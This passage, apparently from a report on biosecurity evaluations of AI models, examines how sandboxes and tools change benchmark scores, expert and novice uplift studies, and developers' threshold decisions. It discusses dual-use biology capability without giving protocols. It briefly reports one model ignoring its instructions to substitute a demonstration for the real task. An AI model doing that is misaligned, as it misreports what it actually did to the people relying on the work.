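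Leading models also already outscore experts on many such questions. On VCT, SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic reported 59% for Opus 5, both more than twice the expert average. A sandbox might raise these scores, but the models would stay above the expert average unless it made them much worse.

A sandbox can't add much to a score that is already near 100% either. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, another RAND report, examined which benchmark tasks still reveal differences between models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In a common version of the method, the chance that a model succeeds is

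```
1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))
```

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates the models. Suppose a is 1 and a sandbox raises the model's ability by one unit. On a task whose difficulty equals the model's original ability, the chance of success rises from 50% to 73%. On a task four units easier, it rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and on one four units harder, from 1.8% to 4.7%. A real sandbox helps with some skills and not others, so it wouldn't raise ability evenly, but the example shows why very easy and very hard tasks both hide its effect.

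Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a group of harder ones still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. The researchers studied what AI can newly do, so their findings don't show whether the remaining hard tasks need code. Some may be hard because they require knowledge people normally gain in a laboratory.

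A small difference between average scores with and without tools can come from a large effect on the tasks that still distinguish one model from another. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks every time, with or without a sandbox, and the sandbox raises its success rate on the other 20 by 25 percentage points. The average rises by only 5 points, so an evaluator who saw only the average might conclude that tools hardly matter.

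Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable on each of two long virology tasks that a model carries out as an agent, working through many steps by itself. Opus 5 scored 0.872 on one and 0.802 on the other, so a slightly worse harness could have put the second score below the threshold. On VCT, an easier test, Opus 5 would have remained above the experts even if its score had been 30 percentage points lower.

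### What agents do with specialist software

Questions about biology are a poor test of whether a model can operate biological software. Lee and colleagues tested whether models could choose a suitable program and then whether they could run one. The seven models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and three open-weight models.

The researchers wrote 61 questions to test whether models could choose the right program. Thirty-two asked which program performs a particular function, such as predicting a protein's structure. The other 29 described a biological design goal that carried some risk, and the model had to work out what kind of program the goal required. Each question came in two formats, one with 53 options and one with none. The models could search the web and answered everything three times.

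On the plain questions, most models scored around 80%, and six of the seven scored above 80% when they had the list of options. Random guessing would have scored only a few per cent. On the design scenarios, many scores were between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, especially for the closed models, but the models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The plain questions and the scenarios covered different problems, so some of the drop may be due to harder questions rather than trouble applying knowledge to a scenario.

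Lee and colleagues tested whether models could operate two programs, one that predicts which changes to a viral protein would help it evade the immune system and one that designs new proteins. They gave the models Python, a command shell, a text editor and web search. Each model made ten attempts at each version of a task, with up to four hours per attempt.

The models often succeeded, but few did so every time. Many failures came from a single mistake in an otherwise reasonable approach. Opus 4.7, for example, failed many of its attempts to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein because its final sequence was the wrong length. Grok 4.3 often found that its machine had no GPU and concluded, contrary to its instructions, that the design program couldn't run. It wrote a simple Python demonstration instead.

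Giving the models more biological information did not reliably improve their performance. On one viral protein, they did worse as the prompts became more detailed, though refusals by some of the strongest models make that result harder to interpret. So even a user who knows a lot of biology may not know which details the model needs.

Lee and colleagues think a person working with the model could probably have corrected many of these mistakes, even without knowing the software beforehand, but they did not test this. If they are right, testing the model alone understates what a user can achieve with it, even when the model has every tool it needs.

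The study can't show how many percentage points tools added, because every model could search the web when choosing a program, and the operation tasks require code. An evaluator who relied on no-tool tests would have no evidence about whether models have this ability.

For the protein design task, the researchers scored whether the model used the program sensibly and followed basic requirements. They didn't make the proteins or test their function, so success in the study doesn't mean that a design would work.

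*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* covers more of a protein design project, from planning and finding a structure to generating variants and interpreting predictions about them. "BAIM" stands for "biological AI model", such as the structure predictor AlphaFold 3. Three of the six language models tested refused every task, and performance varied among the others. Even the best were inconsistent at planning, navigating the computing environment and using biological information when they ran the tools.

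When SecureBio later ran ABLE on GPT-5.5, the model performed about as well as other leading models on the attempts it didn't refuse, but it refused so often that there were few of these to judge. On some tasks, its overall accuracy was higher than the share of attempts it didn't refuse, because it declined the request and then solved much of it as an "alternative". An evaluator who automatically scored those refusals as zero would have missed some of what the model could do.

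### Tests that require code can miss knowledge

A code-required task can make a model look less capable for the opposite reason to a no-tool test. Suppose two invented models take both kinds of test, and experts average 60% on each:

| | No-tool test | Code-required test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% |
| Model B | 45% | 75% |

Model A knows the biology but can't reliably turn it into a working program. It could still help a skilled programmer who lacks biological knowledge. Model B is more useful to someone who needs the computation done. An evaluator who ran only the no-tool test would miss the risk from B, and one who ran only the code-required test would miss the risk from A.

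DISSECT found drops as large as model A's on matched tasks. Small programming errors that have little to do with biology can also lower a score. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 reason well about the biology in ABC-Bench but sometimes make simple mistakes, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. Such an error would matter to a user who expected the model to do everything, but a user with some programming experience could fix it in seconds.

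A developer could run both tests and treat a pass on either as a warning. This would catch both invented models but also produce more false alarms. If a model below the threshold had a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, and the tests were independent, it would have a 9.75% chance of passing at least one. A developer might accept the extra false alarms for a dangerous capability, or repeat the test the model passed.

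### Calls to test models and biological tools together

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that developers should test whether a model helps people modify biological AI models or build new ones, as well as whether it can use existing software. They make this argument in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 post for the research organisation GovAI that gives their own views and not an official GovAI position.

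According to Righetti and colleagues, most leading companies already test whether their language models provide dangerous biological information or help people operate biological AI models. The researchers see no sign that companies systematically test whether language models help people modify or build biological AI models. Much of that work is programming, so a test that only allows text answers can't show whether a language model could finish it.

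Righetti and colleagues are less certain about how dangerous the ability would be. A biological AI model also needs good training data, which can be far more expensive than the computing. If suitable data is the main obstacle, even a big improvement in programming might add little risk. They think data may be a strong limit but expect its importance to vary between problems.

In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also argues that evaluations should cover language models and biological tools in combination, because the combination may have capabilities that neither has alone. The Forum is concerned that less skilled people will be able to use advanced tools and that experts will be able to do more with them.

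The Forum's support matters because its members run many of these tests, but it isn't independent evidence that agents can operate these tools, since the Forum relies on the study by Lee and colleagues for that claim. Neither the Forum nor Righetti and colleagues ask developers to publish scores with and without tools on the same tasks. Righetti and colleagues want the new tests to be private, which would protect sensitive details but make it harder for outsiders to know which tools a model had been able to use.

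### Which published tests gave models tools

Developers and outside testers already use a mixture of question tests and agentic tasks. The table compares the biological tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 5 with the main ones that SecureBio ran on GPT-5.5:

| Model and test | Tools available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, two long virology tasks | Agentic, but the system card doesn't list the tools | 0.802 and 0.872, with scores above 0.80 considered notable |
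| Opus 5, VCT | The system card doesn't say | 59%, compared with 22.1% for experts |
| Opus 5, DNA fragment design | The system card doesn't list them | Succeeded on 7 of 10 targets, with 10 needed for the lower of two concern levels |
| Opus 5, RNA design | Scientific Python libraries and a GPU | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people |
| Opus 5, virus shell prediction | Machine learning libraries and a GPU, but no internet | Better than a standard protein model |
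| GPT-5.5, four question tests | None mentioned | Above the human experts |
| GPT-5.5, ABC-Bench | Python, a shell and programs for each task | Above the median expert |
| GPT-5.5, ABLE | Python, a shell, web search and biological AI models | Too many refusals for a firm conclusion |

Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for details of the virology and DNA tasks. Neither Anthropic nor SecureBio reports scores both with and without a sandbox for any of these tests. SecureBio's question tests and agentic tests also cover different tasks.

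Anthropic's virus shell test is the closest to a proper comparison. It concerns adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that carry genes into cells for gene therapy. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, and the model had to predict which would assemble correctly. Anthropic ran the test with five sets of resources and eight attempts at each:

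- no protein model and no data to train one;
- an existing protein model;
- data on another type of the same virus, from which the model could train its own predictor;
- a general protein database for the same purpose;
- both sources of data.

The score was the chance that the model would rank a variant that assembles above one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Anthropic considered the result notable if the model beat the existing protein model without access to it or to the training data. Opus 5 met this standard. With the virus data, alone or combined with the database, it also beat Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, partly because it corrected more consistently for misleading patterns in the data.

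Anthropic calls the first condition "reasoning only", but it doesn't appear to be a no-tool test, because the description of the set-up includes a GPU and machine learning libraries and makes no exception for that condition. The experiment therefore measures how much a protein model and data help a system that can already run code. Adding a sixth condition with no code execution would show what the sandbox itself contributes.

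OpenAI has included specialist software in its tests since at least the o1 model. Lee and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's o1 system card, a specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded in 10% of attempts at a task involving AlphaFold, while o1 and the other versions scored zero. They also complain that developers' studies of this kind often lack detailed methods or cover too few models.

Published outside tests of Google DeepMind's models show the same split between questions and agentic tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above all the human experts on VCT in SecureBio's tests, and Lee and colleagues tested a preview of the same model with biological software. The Frontier Model Forum cites a July 2026 statement by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs as evidence that developers see better evaluation of AI agents as a near-term biosecurity priority. Stating that priority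 doesn't establish which tools Google DeepMind provides in its own biology tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute lists a Python interpreter as one of its elicitation techniques. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes the Institute's work under cyber security and alignment, but lists no biological tests by the Institute.

### How the results entered the decision

Anthropic's actual thresholds describe what people could do with a model, unlike the invented example, in which a score above 60% automatically triggered stronger safeguards. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind. Individual test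 scores are evidence about these abilities, but no single score determines whether a model has reached a threshold.

For CB-1, Anthropic relied mainly on a comparison with earlier models. It said it was difficult to be fully confident that a model had reached the threshold, but it had already treated less capable models as if they had. It therefore took the same precaution with Opus 5 and later with Claude Sonnet 5.5, as Anthropic explains on its Transparency Hub. An understated score would do little harm here because the safeguards would apply anyway.

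Understating a model's capability is riskier when a developer is first deciding whether the model needs stronger safeguards, as Anthropic was in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covered LAB-Bench questions, long virology tasks, short computational biology tasks and trials with people. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed the stronger safeguards, so it applied them. If a developer must rule out that need before leaving the safeguards off, a model's failure on a no-tool test is weak evidence for leaving them off.

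The CB-2 tests in which Opus 5 certainly had tools suggested high capability. It exceeded Anthropic's lower threshold for notable performance on the RNA task and the only threshold on the virus shell task, and it did about as well as Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic still judged that Opus 5 hadn't reached CB-2, and its main additional evidence came from a small experiment outside the regular tests.

In this experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run, after giving up on part of the goal, and none in another, where it spent much of its time repeatedly checking its work.

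The experiment had only three runs. A different prompt or harness might have stopped the endless checking, given how much LatchBio's added instructions affected an earlier Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't repeated these experiments at scale and that even experts find it hard to get the most scientific help from a model. The experiment is good evidence that Opus 5 can fail at long projects in this set-up, but weaker evidence that a well-resourced team couldn't get it to succeed.

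The comparison with Mythos 5 also depends on how far below the CB-2 threshold that model was. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Opus 5.5 in September because, according to that model's *System Card* (2026), it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

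The definition of CB-2 has also changed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical review of an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the threshold used to cover significant help to attackers in general but now requires the model to replace world-leading specialists, a standard he considers strictly harder to meet. Anthropic had described the change as a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it as an updated threshold.

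Under the older wording, a large gain from a sandbox on a short design task could have been direct evidence that a model significantly helps attackers. The same gain is less informative under the newer wording, because a model can do well on a two-hour task and still be unable to replace a specialist over a whole project.

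## From test tasks to real research and laboratory work

A biologist needs DNA fragments that join correctly, an analysis that withstands scrutiny or cells that stay alive. A model's score with tools predicts success at these jobs only to the extent that the test resembles them, and tests most closely resemble short tasks done on a computer.

### Experts and models on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues gave the three ABC-Bench tasks to eight models and a group of experts. Each model attempted each task ten times at its highest reasoning setting. The models had Python, Biopython and a command shell for the fragment design task, and they also had web search and the manufacturer's simulator for the robot task. The third task concerns the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, and the researchers keep its prompt private for safety reasons.

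The experts had a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning work and at least two years of Python. They could spend up to five hours on a task, couldn't use AI, and worked for 175 hours in total. A score of 1 means that an answer met every criterion, and partly correct answers earned partial credit:

| Task | Experts | Expert mean | Model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
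| DNA fragment design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| DNA order screening | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. These scores exclude attempts that the models refused. Only four models answered the screening task often enough to get a usable score, and Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design covers only the 42% of attempts it didn't refuse.

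The median expert was also a very low bar on fragment design. According to the percentiles that Liu and colleagues report, a model averaging 0.75 beat seven of the twelve experts, one averaging 0.76 beat eleven, and one with a perfect score still beat only eleven. Together with the mean of 0.33, this implies that one expert got everything right, four scored about 0.75 and the other seven scored zero:

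```
(1 × 1.00 + 4 × 0.75 + 7 × 0) / 12 ≈ 0.33
```

Any score above zero therefore beat the median expert. The robot task results are more impressive, because six of the eight models outscored every expert.

The seven trained biologists could probably design DNA fragments, but they had to submit a Python function that would do it, while the models submitted the fragments themselves. The comparison therefore partly measures coding. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a working biologist would more naturally use a web-based design tool or do the job by hand. The researchers corrected simple syntax errors before scoring, but some of the experts' remaining mistakes were errors in the logic of their programs. Others were biological, such as ruling out stretches of DNA that would have worked as overlaps.

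The experts had one advantage, an earlier version of the prompt with more hints, including suitable lengths for the fragments and overlaps and a list of useful Biopython functions. The researchers dropped these hints for the models because newer models did better without them. It is hard to know which difference mattered more. The scores are good evidence that models can design fragments that pass the checks, but much weaker evidence that they understand cloning better than the experts do.

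### From the simulator to a real robot

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a model's scripts could assemble real DNA. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, one of the leading models at the time, with an OpenTrons Flex robot. A person gave the model the instructions from a commercial DNA assembly kit, live photographs of the robot's deck and the starting DNA concentrations, and told it which wells held the reagents and DNA. The model had to read the layout from the photographs, calculate the volumes and write a script to run the whole procedure.

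The model misnamed plastic plates and often gave wrong commands for the robot's gripper. The person passed back error messages until each script loaded, and the robot then ran it without further changes. The researchers put the product into bacteria and sequenced the plasmids, which showed that all three experiments had produced the expected DNA.

This was a higher success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its work thoroughly with the simulator available to it, whereas the person in the laboratory kept returning errors until none were left. If they are right, the with-tools score understated what the model could do for a user who only had to copy and paste error messages. A harness could provide the same help by running each submission through the simulator and returning any errors before grading it.

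Other differences could explain the result. The simulated task used an older OpenTrons robot, the OT-2, with a different layout. The test DNA, supplied with the kit as a positive control, is about as easy to assemble as DNA gets. A real reaction may tolerate a slightly wrong volume that an automatic grader would mark as a failure. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

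The experiment is still unusually direct evidence, because the sequencing results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the script. The evidence applies to a well-documented procedure for which people chose the method and supplied the materials.

### Analyses that take hours

Most benchmarks for scientific agents consist of analyses that would take a person about an hour, according to the announcement of *BixBench3*. Each of the 20 tasks in BixBench3 is based on a published study. The model receives the raw data, a research objective and instructions on which methods to use. It must produce four to 14 result files, such as a table of genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. A task's score is the share of its result files that match the published ones closely enough.

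The models could use Python, the statistical language R and a command shell for up to 24 hours on a machine with 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. A separate language model reviewed their requests to access other websites and blocked anything that might reveal the answers, such as the original paper.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored lowest of the 13 models, at 0.00. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48, Kimi K3 scored 0.47, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46. Each model attempted each task only once, so the order of these four means very little. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, partly because it formatted some files incorrectly on three tasks.

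An average attempt took 6.8 hours and 695 turns and cost $43. Using more computation didn't reliably raise scores. Models that scored at least 0.40 used an average of 28 to 179 million tokens per task, while weaker models used 8 to 285 million.

Models did much worse on the largest datasets, averaging 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 GB of raw data, compared with 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB and 0.37 on those with less than 50 GB. The researchers included only studies they judged feasible within the time and computing limits, so a lack of computing power is probably not the main reason for the drop.

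Long chains of analysis were harder too, though the pattern is uneven:

| Steps from the raw data | Files | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 56 | 0.30 |
| Two | 44 | 0.44 |
| Three or more | 38 | 0.24 |

*BixBench3* suggests that early errors accumulate over a long analysis. That could explain the low score after three or more steps, but not why files one step from the raw data passed less often than files two steps away. The groups contain different kinds of file, and some may be harder to match.

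The grading is also fairly strict. For a table of gene activity, the grader multiplies together measures of how well the model recovered the rows, the columns and the numbers. A table that scores 0.95 on rows, 1.00 on columns and 0.84 on numbers gets

```
0.95 × 1.00 × 0.84 = 0.798
```

and fails, because the pass mark is 0.80. To set that mark, the researchers asked experts to rate 25 files that models had produced. The files that experts thought preserved the main biological meaning had an average score of 0.80. If the pass mark is the average score of the acceptable files, then many acceptable files, perhaps around half, must fall below it. The top score of 0.48 may therefore understate how much of the work a scientist could have used.

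GPT-5.5 reviewed a condensed record of every run and labelled what had gone wrong. Stopping too early and repeating a failed step were both about twice as common in the lowest-scoring group as in all runs. GPT-5.5 could see the scores, which may have influenced its labels. But both failures are plausible in a run with hundreds of turns, and more software wouldn't fix them.

Even a perfect score on *BixBench3* wouldn't show that a model can plan a study, because the instructions specify the methods. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* paper argues that existing biology tests don't thoroughly assess expert judgement, such as weighing imperfect evidence and justifying the next step. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* similarly argues that existing tests don't adequately assess creative solutions to messy, open-ended problems. Both companies had a reason to stress the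 gap because they were introducing new benchmarks, but the *BixBench3* researchers acknowledge the same limit in their own test.

Long tests also leave out the conversation between a scientist and an assistant. *OmicsBench* (2026) points out that *BixBench3* and similar benchmarks present the whole objective in a single request and give no feedback between steps. A supervisor who checked the first result files might catch a wrong setting before it spoiled later results, but might also make the task harder by changing the plan halfway through. A score from a single request could therefore underestimate or overestimate performance on supervised work.

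### Finishing an analysis and getting it right

A model can complete every step of an analysis and still produce an unreliable result. *BioAgent Bench* has ten tasks that can each be finished within four hours using 48 GB of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The grader, GPT-5.1, was instructed to prioritize evidence that the model had finished the analysis over numerical accuracy.

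The researchers then ran GPT-5.2 four times on the same tasks to see whether its results agreed. For lists of genes and similar results, they divided the number of items two lists shared by the number of distinct items in the two combined. The nine tasks with repeated runs averaged 0.48, which is the score for two lists of 100 genes with 65 in common (65/135). (The paper gives 0.43, which is the average if the tenth task counts as zero.) Two tasks gave identical results every time, while two others gave lists with almost nothing in common.

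Some of this variation is legitimate, because biologists can reasonably choose different statistical methods for the same data. But a user who runs the analysis once cannot tell how much the answer depends on choices the model happened to make.

In another test, the researchers corrupted some of the input files. GPT-5.2 flagged the problem in seven of the ten tasks, but in at least four of those it carried on anyway, either trying to work around the bad data or continuing until a program failed. In one of the three tasks where it missed the problem, the sample information was scrambled and contradicted the prompt, and the model used it to produce incorrect results.

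The researchers also added decoy files, which the model used in two tasks. In one, it loaded every file whose name had the right ending, including the genome of an unrelated organism. In the other, it searched a virus database when the task required a bacterial one. Both programs would run without an error, like the plasmid script that missed a cut site.

Adding irrelevant text to the prompt cut the share of completed steps by an average of 28 percentage points. Completion fell by 100 points on three tasks but rose by 75 on another. The researchers ran each altered version only once, and GPT-5.2's results varied a lot even when nothing changed, so these counts only roughly indicate how often such failures happen. They are still enough to establish that a high completion rate doesn't guarantee careful work.

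*BioAgent Bench* also roughly compares written planning with execution. The researchers asked models to write a plan for each analysis without running anything, and GPT-5.1 rated the plans from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with how much of the analysis the models later completed, so differences in planning account for a little over a third of the differences in completion (0.61² ≈ 0.37). GPT-5.1 graded both planning and completion, which may have inflated the correlation. A text-only planning test therefore helps somewhat in predicting which models will finish, but it is a poor substitute for running them.

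### Two studies of novices

Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied work done entirely on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied novices working in a physical laboratory.

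| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Work | Questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks | Five laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Control group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Models | Mainly from the first half of 2025 | Mid-2025 models from three companies |
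| Result without models | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% finished the main sequence |
| Result with models | Over 17% accuracy | 5.2% finished the main sequence |

Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people without a science background, who alternated between answering questions with models and without them. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and Python experience did the longer coding tasks, each working either with models or without.

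Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% when they used models, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. This is a very large effect, although most answers remained wrong. The main result is reported as a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

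On the ABC-Bench fragment task, novices with models averaged 0.78 and novices without them averaged 0.17. Experts in the study by Liu and colleagues averaged 0.33 without AI. The two studies may have used different versions of the task, but the comparison suggests that a model can make up for a lack of cloning experience when the job is to produce a correct file.

Models didn't help on the long virology task, where the control group scored 0.58 and the group with models scored 0.53. Both groups received the key research paper in advance, so the models had less to add. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the prompt for the human participants, which makes this result harder to interpret.

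Novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On LAB-Bench questions, for example, the best model scored 0.61 alone, while novices using models scored 0.42. On a set of questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, the novices did better, scoring 0.28 to the best model's 0.21. A model's own score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a person will achieve with it.

The study's main weakness is that the same ten people answered all the short questions, so the results could depend on how those ten used the models. The participants also knew which condition they were in, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some used AI when they shouldn't have.

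Hong and colleagues ran a larger and more rigorous trial, with a preregistered main outcome, random assignment to two groups and assessors who did not know who had used a model. Participants had almost no laboratory experience and received only safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. Nobody told them which materials or methods to use. The models ran without the filters that normally block risky biology requests.

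The main outcome was completing all three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling two plasmids and producing a harmless virus that carries a gene into cells. Four of the 77 people who could use models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 who could not. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. A larger share of the group with models also completed 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times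 as likely, but its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

The trial's designers expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with models to finish the main sequence. But so few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Why both results can be right

Small numbers alone don't explain the difference between the two studies' results. If models had raised the odds of finishing the laboratory sequence by a factor of 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did. The uplift was almost certainly smaller on the laboratory sequence than on the computer tasks.

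The likely reason is that the two studies measured different skills. A novice answering a question on a computer only has to submit the right answer. In the laboratory, they also have to handle cells without contaminating them, notice when the cells look unhealthy and repeat a procedure that failed for no obvious reason. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty lay in seeing how to do things.

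A large gain on one step can also disappear in the result for a whole project. Suppose a project has three independent steps, and a novice has a 20% chance of getting through the computational step, a 50% chance of growing the cells and a 20% chance of producing the virus. Their chance of finishing is

```
0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.02
```

or 2%. If a model raises the computational step to 80% and changes nothing else, the chance of finishing rises to 8%. In a trial with about 77 people in each group, six people would finish with the model and one or two without it, which is too small a difference to be statistically significant. The model would have quadrupled the chance of success, and the trial would probably miss it.

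The plasmid task in the trial is a real example of such a computational step. Participants had to choose the right pieces from 17 DNA fragments with known sequences. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents, so participants with models asked for materials sooner but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones. Code can match fragments to a target sequence exactly. However, Hong and colleagues compared people with and without models, not models with and without a sandbox, so their results don't show how many of these errors running code would have prevented. Code could have helped participants choose the fragments, but not grow the bacteria afterwards.

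Neither study tested trained biologists using AI, although the case for uplift may be stronger for them. Experts can recognise a wrong sequence and ask better questions, and they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, but they have less to gain on routine steps. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could correct many of an agent's mistakes with biological software, which is another reason to test people and agents together.

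Both studies also used models from 2025, mostly as assistants that people consulted, whereas the best agents of 2026 can work for hours by themselves. To measure what a sandbox adds for an expert, researchers could randomly assign biologists to work without AI, with a model that only writes text, or with the same model and a sandbox. Their project would need to include both computer work and laboratory work, with a separate score for each step, because a single score could hide a large effect on one step, as in the example above.

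### Which real tasks a sandbox score can stand for

A with-tools score is most informative when the test task is the same as the user's task, because a good test then gives close to direct evidence of what the model can do for the user. A model that reliably counts cut sites or designs valid fragments for unfamiliar test sequences can do the same for a user who supplies the right sequence, provided the sequence is about as long as those in the test.

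Writing scripts for laboratory robots probably also belongs in this group, at least for standard, well-documented procedures. The evidence is three successful experiments with one model, though newer models scored higher in simulation. The score covers only the script, and someone still has to choose the experiment and prepare the materials.

Evaluators need a long test to measure whether a model can analyze a whole study, because LABBench2's short sequence questions don't test whether it will give up after 500 turns or mishandle 200 GB of raw data. A score on a test like *BixBench3* is a reasonable guide to how well a model can follow a specified method, as long as a person checks the output. The score is weak evidence of whether the model would have chosen a good method or noticed a corrupt file, so evaluators have to test those abilities separately, with open-ended tasks and deliberately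 damaged data.

A sandbox score doesn't measure whether someone can grow cells or produce a virus, and it doesn't reliably predict what a novice will achieve even on a computer. Measuring either requires tests with people. In a risk assessment, a high score is good evidence that a model can remove a computational obstacle, but the user still has to do the laboratory work that follows.
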